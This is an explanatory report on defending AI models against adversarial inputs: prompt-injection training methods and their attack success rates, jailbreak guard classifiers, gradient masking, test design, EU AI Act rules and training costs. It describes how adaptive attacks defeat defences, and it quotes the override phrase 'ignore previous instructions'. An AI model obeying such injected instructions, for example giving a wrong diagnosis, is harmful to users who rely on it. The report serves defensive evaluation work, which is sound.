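Adaptive testing has broken most published defences against prompt injection, including several that had stopped nearly every fixed attack. For example, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, tested Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B with PISmith, an attack that trains a separate language model against each defence. PISmith succeeded on 94.0% of the test inputs with the defence in place, compared with 97.9% for the original model.

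Peng and colleagues blame the way the training scores answers. A model may give the omelette recipe and then add a paragraph on yoga, which makes the answer partly right, but a method that scores whole answers can't identify which part is wrong.

SecOPD scores every token (a word or piece of a word). The model in training is given "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model, which is given only "Omelette.", then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Tokens from the recipe score well, so training makes them more likely. Tokens about yoga score badly because the clean input doesn't mention yoga.

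This reduced PISmith's success rate to 9.0%. The training examples contained only simple injections, none of them optimised by a search. Such examples gave little protection for pictures and malware, so this result is an exception. A plausible reason is that the model can learn a general rule to ignore instructions in the part marked as data, whereas no such rule separates harmless pixel changes from harmful ones.

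The average usefulness score over seven tests stayed at 88.1%, but it hides some new faults. Peng and colleagues examined 46 maths problems that the original model had solved and the SecOPD model hadn't. Only four failures came from faulty mathematics. In 20, the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled the final answer, and in ten it stopped too early. A company would want to check for such faults on its own tasks before releasing a model.

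SecPO uses adversarial training instead. For each example, an attacking model writes eight versions of the injection in each of 30 rounds, and a judging model scores how well each one works. The best of the 240 attempts goes into training with the usual preferred and rejected answers. As in adversarial training for image models, the search targets the current version of the model being trained.

SecPO also changes the loss. SecAlign's formula compares the trained model with the original model's insecure behaviour on the injected input. SecPO's formula compares it with the original model's behaviour on the clean input. Suppose that on "Omelette." alone, the original model gives the recipe a log-probability of −30 and the yoga answer −120. The trained model from the earlier example gave them −38 and −65. The bracket is now (−38 + 30) − (−65 + 120) = −63, so the loss is about 6.3 instead of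 0.04. Training therefore keeps making the yoga answer less likely long after it would have almost stopped under SecAlign's formula.

The table shows the results on Qwen3.6-27B. The searched attacks in it had up to 800 attempts per task, and PISmith had ten.

| | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Text tasks, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
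| Text tasks, searched attack | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Office tasks, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Office tasks, searched attack | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Office tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Chen and colleagues ran the search while training a smaller Llama model, saved the injections, and then trained Qwen on them. Reusing a fixed set failed against the patches that hide objects from cameras, but here the protection carried over to a different model and to attacks that the training hadn't used. In the researchers' comparisons, the searched examples cut attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

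The SecPO model was also less likely than Meta-SecAlign to follow injections that resemble the user's task. In one test of 481 cases, the user asked for a diagnosis and the injection was an instruction to give a plausible but wrong one. Meta-SecAlign followed the injection in 55.1% of cases and SecPO in 12.3%.

The 8.8% for office tasks comes from seven successful attacks in only 80 cases, so the true rate on similar tasks could be from about 4% to 17%. Judging whether an attack succeeded is also difficult. Three papers report failure rates of 2.9%, 6.4% and 28.9% for Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B under fixed attacks on text tasks. They use different rules for counting an attack as successful, which may explain part of the gap.

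Sizhe Chen is the first author of the StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO papers and helped supervise SecOPD. To their credit, Chen and co-authors have reported the failures of their earlier methods. But each new method looked strong when it came out, and outside researchers have had little time to attack the latest two.

### Figures for commercial models

Most companies rent a model from a supplier and can't repeat this training. The table lists attack success rates for some commercial models and who measured them.

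| Model | Test | Attack success | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Office tasks, fixed attacks | 0.2% | Chen and colleagues, for Meta-SecAlign |
| GPT-5 | Text tasks, fixed attacks | 52.6% | The same researchers |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Office tasks, fixed attacks | 2.3% | The same researchers |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text tasks, fixed attacks | 74.6% | The same researchers |
| GPT-5.5 | DTaP, fixed attacks | 20.8% | Chen and colleagues, for SecPO |
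| Claude Opus 4.6 | DTaP, fixed attacks | 8.1% | The developers of DTaP |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Calendar, adaptive attack | 94.6% | Google DeepMind |

DTaP is a collection of difficult assistant tasks with strong injections prepared in advance. The SecPO version of Qwen scored 7.6% on it, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 and much better than GPT-5.5. But each model ran in different tool-handling software, which could explain some of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since.

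The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. GPT-5 almost never took a harmful action in the office tasks, but it followed more than half of the injections in the text tasks, where most injections ask for something harmless. Its supplier may have concentrated on preventing dangerous actions, which is reasonable for an assistant that sends emails. That focus would be less reassuring for a company that uses the model to score job applications, where an attacker only needs the model to add a harmless-looking "10".

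Only Google's figure in this table comes from the model's supplier. AI laboratories also publish system cards, which are safety reports on particular models. A buyer who finds a prompt injection figure in one should check whether the attacks adapted to the model and whether the supplier's other safeguards were switched on during the test.

### Guard models for jailbreaks

Training a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes doesn't help against jailbreaks, because a jailbreaker types the instruction as the user. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and often add a guard, a classifier that checks the request, the answer or both and blocks what it classifies as forbidden. Guards resemble spam filters, and augmentation helps both in similar ways.

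*Rapid Response* (2024) proposed generating many variants of a few observed jailbreaks and retraining the guard on the enlarged set. This greatly reduced the success of both the observed kinds of jailbreak and kinds the guard hadn't seen, though refusals of harmless requests rose modestly. How well the guard handled new attacks depended strongly on the quality of the generated variants. The method can repair a guard quickly, but the first attackers to find a new jailbreak will still get through.

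*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic can train guards before an attack occurs, using synthetic data based on a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The developers then vary these examples, for instance by paraphrasing or translating them, so that the guard recognises a forbidden request in another style or language. They also add large numbers of harmless requests and answers to limit false alarms.

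One guard reads the request and another reads the answer as the model writes it. The second guard helps because a jailbreak may disguise the request, but the attacker still needs an answer that contains the forbidden information. When the policy changes, the company can rewrite the constitution and generate new training data.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents an improved system whose guard checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful in context. A small classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a larger one. The system also includes simple classifiers that use the protected model's internal calculations as input.

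The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no single jailbreak got it to answer all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is strong evidence against a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question. The result doesn't show what share of individual attacks the system catches, and a jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight questions would still have counted as a failure.

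Even when a guard refuses very few requests, most of its refusals can be mistakes. Suppose a million requests include 20 real jailbreak attempts, and the guard blocks 18 of them along with 482 harmless requests. About 96% of the blocked requests are then harmless. A company should therefore offer blocked users a way to rephrase or appeal, and shouldn't treat a blocked request as proof of bad intent.

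### Blocking harmless text

Augmentation can make wrongful blocking worse. If every training example containing "ignore previous instructions" is labelled "attack", a guard may learn to block those words wherever they appear. It might then block a security newsletter that quotes them, or a customer's message that says "Please ignore my previous email, the meeting is at three."

SecAlign's empty answers came from a similar mistake, although the trigger was an instruction's position rather than its wording. In both cases, a superficial feature coincided with attacks in the training data. As with phishing filters, the remedy is to add harmless messages that contain the same words. The company should also report the false-alarm rate on these messages separately, because they are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the overall rate.

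Training on examples that contain injected instructions can make a model better at treating commands as text to work on, rather than overcautious about them. In the Meta-SecAlign tests, Chen and colleagues asked models to reword sentences such as orders and requests without carrying them out. The original 70-billion-parameter Llama did this correctly 19.8% of the time, and the trained version 78.9%. A company needs this ability when its assistant translates manuals or summarises emails full of requests.

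Other methods reduced usefulness more than SecOPD did. Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen with a method that gives each whole answer a single score for whether it follows the injection. Fixed attacks on office tasks succeeded 0.7% of the time against this model, compared with 4.7% for SecOPD. But without an attack, it completed only 82.5% of the tasks, compared with 90.7% for SecOPD and 92.8% for the original model.

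A filter can also cause false alarms without providing much protection. Shi and colleagues tested one that blocks text with unusual wording, and set it to flag 1% of harmless text. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because it used normal sentences. If a company processes 100,000 harmless emails a day, this filter would block about 1,000 of them.

### What a company can train itself

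A company that runs an open model on its own computers can do all the training described here. The starting examples are public, and the program creates the injections and both answers without human labelling. The company can also download a finished Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD or SecPO model. The injections SecPO found by search are public too, so the company can train on strong examples without running the search itself.

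Meta-SecAlign lets a company adjust the strength of the defence after training. The method stores its changes to the model separately from the original weights, so the company can apply them in full or in part. When more of the change is applied, attacks succeed less often, but the model's average usefulness falls slightly.

A company that rents a closed model depends on its supplier for this kind of protection. It can still train its own guard on attacks from its own records, and use the warnings and filters the supplier's model accepts. It may know things the supplier doesn't, such as which phrases appear in its customers' ordinary emails, so its guard can raise fewer false alarms than a general one.

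The company's own software has to label untrusted text for the model. Meta-SecAlign and its successors are designed to receive emails, web pages and documents in a message type reserved for untrusted data, and some suppliers use the message type for tool output in the same way. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into the chat box, the software will normally label the whole message as the user's. The model will then treat an instruction in that email as the employee's request, and its training to ignore instructions in untrusted data won't apply.

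## How can a company show that the protection is real?

A company can attack both the defended model and an undefended one trained on the same data, then compare the results. The comparison is convincing only if some of the attacks were not used in training, and at least one comes from somebody who knows how the defence works and is trying to beat it. Many published defences did well in easier tests but then failed against this kind of informed attack. The EU's AI Act will require consumer lenders to take measures against adversarial inputs where appropriate, but it doesn't prescribe augmentation.

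### A test in eight steps

Suppose a bank has adversarially trained its loan model with PGD and wants to know what it has gained.

1. Write the threat model, including how many applications the applicant can submit.
2. Train a baseline on the same records, with the same type of model and the same care, but without the defence. Otherwise an apparent gain may come from newer data or a larger network.
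3. Measure both models on unaltered applications. Set the thresholds so that both refuse the same share of good applicants, because a model can look robust simply by refusing more people.
4. Run the attack used in training.
5. Run attacks from families held out of training. Two versions of PGD with different step sizes belong to one family, while a search that recombines altered records belongs to another.
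6. Run an adaptive attack, designed for this particular defence.
7. Raise the number of steps until the attack stops improving, then raise the budget.
8. Repeat the whole test, including the training, with several random seeds. Repeating only the attack hides the differences between one training run and the next.

The altered applications should obey the bank's own rules throughout, such as the instalment formula.

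*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends stating whether the attacker knows the model's design, weights, training method and training data, and whether the attacker can query the model. It recommends always assuming that the attacker has at least the design, the training method and query access. It also rejects limits on the attacker's computing power, since a defence isn't more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. A limit on the number of live applications is reasonable, though, because the bank can enforce it.

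These assumptions describe a stronger attacker than a card thief, who can't see most of the record. But a bank that tests only against a poorly informed thief won't know what happens if an employee leaks the model. The bank can run both tests and report the results separately.

The result should be a specific claim, for example that the model declines at least 60% of bad applications when applicants can misstate their income by up to 10% and know exactly how the model works.

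How a company combines several attacks also affects the result. Suppose one attack gets frauds 1 to 4 out of ten past the model, and another gets frauds 4 to 7 past it. The model still catches 60% of the frauds under each attack alone. But an attacker who can choose either attack for each fraud gets seven past the model, so it catches only 30%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this lower figure.

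### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Gradient masking occurs when a model gives an attack such as PGD no useful gradient to follow, although harmful changes still exist.

For example, the bank might sort incomes into bands of $500 before scoring them. Raising an income of $2,400 by one dollar leaves it in the same band, so the score doesn't change and the gradient for income is zero. PGD then never changes the income, and the test may find no successful attack. But a broker who reports the income as $2,900 moves the application into a higher band and may well get the loan.

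Decision trees have the same property, because they split each field at fixed thresholds. A team testing XGBoost therefore needs attacks that use the model's scores or decisions.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018, and whose developers claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits the developers had set. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the researchers couldn't disprove the developers' claims about them.

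One of the seven, thermometer encoding, resembles the income bands. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with full access to the model. Accuracy was only 67% against adversarial pictures made on a different model, although an attack without access to the defended model should have done less damage.

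Athalye and colleagues then used a stronger attack, which ran each picture through the encoding as usual but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function. Robust accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had therefore made the model easier to attack, probably because the developers had trained the model against a weak attack.

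Randomness can also mask gradients. Another of the seven defences resized each picture at random and added a border of random width before classifying it. An attack computed for one arrangement failed against the next, and the developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They considered an attack over many more arrangements computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random arrangements and reduced accuracy to 0%. A bank that randomly blanks fields when it scores a payment, as in the defence that Ant Group employees helped develop, would need to average over the blanking in the same way to test this defence. Randomized smoothing doesn't depend on masking gradients, because its guarantee comes from a proof.

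A third kind of defence cleans the input with a generative model before classifying it. PixelDefend, one example, had a claimed accuracy of 46%, but an adapted attack cut it to 9%. *Keep It Real* (2025) found mixed results for defences that compress and reconstruct each picture. Adaptive attacks made accuracy collapse for one compression model, but reduced it only slightly for models that produced more realistic reconstructions. Protection that relies on a cleaning step may therefore be real, but it needs harder testing.

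### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe five signs that an attack has failed because of masked gradients.

- A one-step attack does more damage than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success even with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per input, finds harmful changes that the gradient attack missed.
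- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The adversarially trained image model that did worse against one-step FGSM than against PGD showed the first warning sign. A higher score under attack than on clean data is also suspicious, because label leaking can cause it.

The third sign can mislead when the data are business records. If the bank locks the fields that an applicant can't change, a model that relies on those fields can legitimately withstand any change to the others. To check the attack, the tester should unlock every field. The attacker could then copy an approved applicant's record, so the attack should always succeed, and if it doesn't, it is faulty.

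Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied models that read marks on voting papers. Many gave answers with such total confidence that the computer's limited numerical precision turned the gradients into zeros. For one network, raising the budget didn't consistently help the attack, which is the fifth sign. The researchers overcame the problem by changing the attack's loss function. A fraud team whose model often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 should check for the same fault.

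Adversarial training can also make a model seem more robust than it is. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites work which found that some settings of TRADES, the method that balances clean and robust accuracy, masked gradients and led to overestimates of robustness. This qualifies the favourable verdict of 2018. It's also a reason to test a neural network with AutoAttack as well as PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that AutoAttack, a stricter set of attacks, significantly lowered the scores of many models that had seemed reliable.

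The absence of all five signs doesn't prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network and found that the signs don't identify every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation when they published the list.

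Developers still rely on checks for gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues that the detector does not mask its gradients, because attacks carried over from other models had no effect while white-box attacks had a strong one. This is reasonable evidence, but the study leaves a full adaptive test to future work.

The evidence in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) is harder to interpret because part of the defence reduces the precision of its input, which is a known way to mask gradients. The researchers conclude that the robustness is genuine because attacks that don't use gradients succeeded 18.7% to 31.5% of the time, no more often than gradient attacks. They also stress that one of these attacks needed 2,847 queries on average. This protects a company only if it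 can limit queries, and a malware author who buys a copy of the detector can run that many at home.

### Designing an attack for one defence

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it with an adaptive attack themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated 13 published defences whose developers had tested them this way. No single strategy would have defeated all 13. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful tuning to the defence.

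The finding has held up well. The Gemini tests showed the same weakness in fixed attacks on language models. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports it in a related field, where defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training images leaked substantially more once the researchers made simple changes to the attack. *Auto-ART*, which itself proposes automated testing, says no unified procedure yet handles fixed, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems together.

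For a bank's loan model, the tester could start by reading the code and listing everything that happens to an application between submission and decision. Each step suggests a change to the attack:

- If the system rounds a field or sorts it into bands, the tester can calculate gradients as if it didn't, or try the nearest value in each band.
- If the system uses randomness, the tester can average over many draws.
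- If a second model or a filter also checks the application, the attack has to get past both at once.
- If the bank trained on small changes to many fields, the tester can try one large change to a single field.

The tester then runs the attack until more steps no longer improve it. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, while training typically uses ten.

Test results are more convincing if the tester didn't build the defence. Vassilev and colleagues say that people who propose a defence should also try to break it, but that this is difficult and slow, so evaluations tend to be less rigorous than they should be. A developer whose project depends on a good result also has little reason to keep looking for weaknesses.

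The final adaptive attack has to be one that the model hasn't been trained on. If the bank trains on its results, it needs a new attack for the next test. If the bank changes the defence for any other reason, it has to repeat the adaptive attack against the new version.

Good average results can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker needs only one kind of attack that works. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 image models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Although averages had been improving, robust accuracy was below random guessing when only the worst result for each model counted.

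### Why retries matter

Suppose an attack succeeds once in 100 attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep the total below 5% over 100 attempts, the chance per attempt would have to be below about 0.05%.

This calculation matters most when a single successful attack is enough to cause the harm, for example when an assistant sends a customer's passport number to a stranger. For small card frauds, the bank may care more about the average success rate, which is one in 100 attempts.

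Independence often fails, and the true figure can be much lower or higher than 63%.

- The attacker may repeat the same input. A model without randomness gives the same answer every time, so 100 identical applications are no better than one.
- Success may depend on the case. Suppose 2% of forged applications succeed half the time and the rest never do. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each, only about 2% have succeeded.
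- The attacker may learn. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that see only the model's decisions and use them to work out where its boundary lies. Each refusal then makes the next attempt more likely to succeed.
- Attackers may share what works. Once somebody publishes a successful wording for a prompt injection, the next person's chance is no longer 1%.
- The company may intervene. If a bank blocks a card after five failed attempts, the chance of a success on that card is about 5%.

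A tester should therefore make repeated attempts on each case and record how many cases the attack has succeeded on after one, ten and 100 attempts. A single success rate per attempt can be the same whether a few cases are very weak or all of them are slightly weak.

Small tests can also miss a low success rate. A supplier might report that none of 300 attempted attacks succeeded, but a true success rate of 1% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. The test therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just below 1%, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once.

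### Reading a results table

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a bank that trained its loan model against PGD and then followed the eight steps. Each figure is the share of bad applications the model declined, averaged over five training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets. Both models decline 20% of good applications.

| Test (invented numbers) | Undefended model | Defended model |
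|---|---|---|
| Unaltered applications | 70% (69–71) | 68% (66–70) |
| PGD, 10 steps, as in training | 21% (17–26) | 61% (58–63) |
| PGD, 100 steps | 18% (15–22) | 59% (56–62) |
| Held-out search that recombines records | 12% (9–15) | 17% (11–24) |
| Adaptive attack | 11% (8–14) | 13% (8–19) |
| Most harmful attack for each application | 9% (7–12) | 11% (7–16) |
| Adaptive attack, double budget | 3% (2–5) | 4% (2–7) |
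| Adaptive attack, every field unlocked, no limit | 0% (0–0) | 0% (0–0) |

In the second row, the defended model scores two points lower on unaltered applications and 40 points higher under attack. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of ten barely changes the result, so the bank has good evidence that the model resists this kind of PGD attack.

The held-out search undoes nearly all of that. The defended model declines 17% of the altered applications and the undefended model declines 12%, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. Of the bad applications that the defended model declined before they were altered, PGD got about 10% approved and the held-out search got about 75% approved.

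The model seems to have learned to resist the changes PGD makes and little else. Gradient masking is unlikely to be the main explanation, because more steps and a larger budget both help the attacker, and the unlimited attack succeeds every time.

The bank can truthfully claim protection against PGD at the stated budget, but shouldn't claim protection against applicants who falsify their forms. Its next step would be to add examples from the recombining search to the training data, then run a new test with another family of attacks held out from training.

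The seventh row shows that neither version of the model provides much protection when applicants double the changes in the threat model. If applicants can realistically do that, the bank should spend its money on verifying incomes.

### What regulators and customers can ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, according to the text that the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces.

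The article covers errors and faults separately from attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also distinguishes accidental from adversarial causes of failure. A lender therefore needs separate evidence for each.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's consumer loan model is therefore normally high-risk, but that entry doesn't cover its card-fraud detector or a model that scores only companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, names employment as another of the annex's fields, which matters for software that scores job applications. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, which may help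 with borderline cases.

In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties, which were generally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by product-safety law. Systems already in use by the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that plans to add adversarial training to an older model after the deadline should ask its lawyers whether this counts as a significant change.

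The amendment also gives some providers another way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system counts as meeting them if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, and meets certain conditions in that law. That may satisfy a regulator, but a customer still won't know from this how often an altered application gets through.

In the United States, the NIST text by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary guidance. It names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as three kinds of defence that have held up against stronger attacks. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check how a network behaves. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and takes a lot of computation, and a model optimised for robustness may treat groups of people less fairly. Vassilev and colleagues recommend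 measuring these properties together for each new defence. A lender could do this by adding approval rates for different groups to its results table.

Neither Article 15 nor the NIST text requires data augmentation. A company can use it as one of its measures, but has to justify that choice with evidence about its own system.

Customers may also ask about technical standards. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods for assessing neural networks, and ETSI's TS 104 223 (2025) sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but a buyer who wants to know whether the fraud model withstands attacks should still ask for the test results. The European Union gave delays in preparing standards for the AI Act as one reason for the July amendment, so a provider should check which standards the EU has formally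 recognised for Article 15 before relying on one.

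## What does the defence cost to train and keep up?

Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. That is a serious expense for a large image or language model, but a small fraud or credit model still trains quickly. For a small model, the larger drawbacks are likely to be lost accuracy, extra false alarms and the skilled work of attacking each new version.

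### Computing time

Each attack step runs a batch of inputs forward through the network and the error back through it to find how the loss depends on the inputs. Ordinary training only updates the weights, which takes about as much work as one attack step. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. With ten steps, a 20-minute training run takes about 3 hours and 40 minutes.

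Training often takes a little less time than this rule predicts. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with seven attack steps, which is 6.9 times as long rather than 8. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), seven-step training took about six times as long as ordinary training on two graphics processors, but only about twice as long on eight. A company can therefore shorten training by renting more processors, although it pays for all of them.

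The rule assumes that an attack step is only a calculation. Malware examples that a machine has to run and check take much longer. At 45 seconds each, the 1,500 examples in the AIMED experiment would take one machine nearly 19 hours.

### Cheaper ways to train

Shafahi and colleagues shortened training by using a single backward pass through the network to calculate both how to improve the weights and how to make the inputs more harmful. Their method makes both changes at once, then trains on the same batch again with the altered inputs. For example, it can use each batch eight times in a row but make only an eighth as many passes through the data, so the total work hardly changes. Training this way took 785 minutes, and the model classified 46.8% of pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the model that took 5,418 minutes.

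Another option is to generate adversarial examples with a single FGSM step, which roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) started the step from a random point and added other speed-ups. It trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 fast methods using the same network, data and training schedule. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three training runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

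| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation of robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 0.15 | 117 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 0.18 | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 0.15 | 43 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 0.38 | 30 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7% | 43.1% | 5.33 | 32 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5% | 25.27 | 49 |

The best fast methods match multi-step training in less than half the time. But results from FGSM-RS, the random-start method from 2020, varied widely between runs, and ELLE's varied even more. ELLE's figures are consistent with two runs at about 47% robust accuracy and one at about 3%.

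A method that works on one dataset can also fail on another. On CIFAR-100, NuAT scored 14.4% and multi-step PGD with averaging scored 26.9%. LIET worked on all three datasets tested, but Pan and Yao helped develop it, so a test by another group would be useful.

### The sudden collapse of one-step training

The unstable runs are probably cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records one collapse in which accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% during a single pass through the data. The model still resisted the one-step attack used in training, and its accuracy on clean pictures went up.

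Pan also measured how closely the direction of the one-step attack matched that of PGD, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The match fell from 0.82 to zero within 100 batches. The one-step changes were no longer harmful, so the program was in effect training on clean pictures. This is a form of gradient masking, which weak tests miss. For example, the collapsed model had a robust accuracy of 86% when tested with a three-step attack.

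A team that trains with one-step attacks should therefore test the model after every pass by attacking a held-out sample with at least ten steps, and keep the version that does best. Pan and Yao did this for every method in their benchmark. The test evidently missed the weakness in ELLE's bad run, which showed up mainly under AutoAttack, so the team should also run AutoAttack before releasing the model.

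Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent the collapse. *SORA* (2026) describes methods that add random noise to the attack and others that vary its step size. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that limiting the size of the weights helps only partly and that the collapse can return at any point.

Pan's own remedy uses the running average of the weights, which stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. When robust accuracy on the held-out sample drops too far, the program replaces the current weights with the average. Half the CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's method collapsed without this reset, but none of the four runs with it did. Those four averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, practically the same as multi-step training. The reset doesn't work for plain one-step training, because there the average eventually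 drifts too.

### Why robust models make more ordinary mistakes

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations. Tsipras and others showed that the data itself can make accuracy and robustness conflict. Ilyas and others attributed the conflict to features that predict the label well but are easily disturbed by small changes.

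An invented fraud model shows how this can happen. It has 100 independent fields that a fraudster can alter. Each field averages 0.25 for frauds and −0.25 for genuine payments, with a standard deviation of 1, so a single field does little to tell them apart. But the average of all 100 fields has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a model that flags any payment with an average above zero catches 99.4% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine payments.

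A fraudster who lowers every field by 0.5 makes a fraud look exactly like a genuine payment in all 100 fields. Suppose the bank has one more field that the fraudster can't change, which flags 90% of frauds and 10% of genuine payments. To catch 90% of the altered frauds, any model has to flag at least 10% of genuine payments. More training records wouldn't lower that 10%, but another field that the fraudster can't change would.

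The main reply is that much of the accuracy loss seen in practice comes from too few examples. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* cites research in which extra unlabelled data improved the trade-off. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites Stutz and others, who dispute that the two goals conflict in general. They distinguish altered inputs that still resemble real data from those that don't. Both sides can be right, since a model may lose some accuracy to a real conflict and some to a shortage of data.

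In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared each of 186 robust image models from a public leaderboard with an undefended model that had the same or a similar network. The table shows how much lower the robust models' clean accuracy was.

| Pictures and attack | Robust models | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total length up to 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 steps per value | 98 | 7.6 points |
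| ImageNet, up to 4 steps per value | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR with 100 classes, up to 8 steps per value | 38 | 17.5 points |

For about half of these models, Bunzel used the accuracy of a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on the 100-class pictures is 14.0 points, and the other results change little. The newest model dates from 2024.

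The gap in clean-picture accuracy between robust and undefended models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the robust models of 2019 averaged 62.6% on clean pictures, 25 points below the best undefended model of the time. Those of 2024 averaged 77.4%, under 14 points below. Extra data can't explain much of that progress, because 29 of the 30 ImageNet models used only the standard training set. Better networks and training methods probably did more.

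Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, also found that the amount of data matters less than other choices. Across 36 vision models, ten times as much training data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Extra pictures helped the adversarially trained models described earlier more, so more data will probably help a company mainly when combined with that training.

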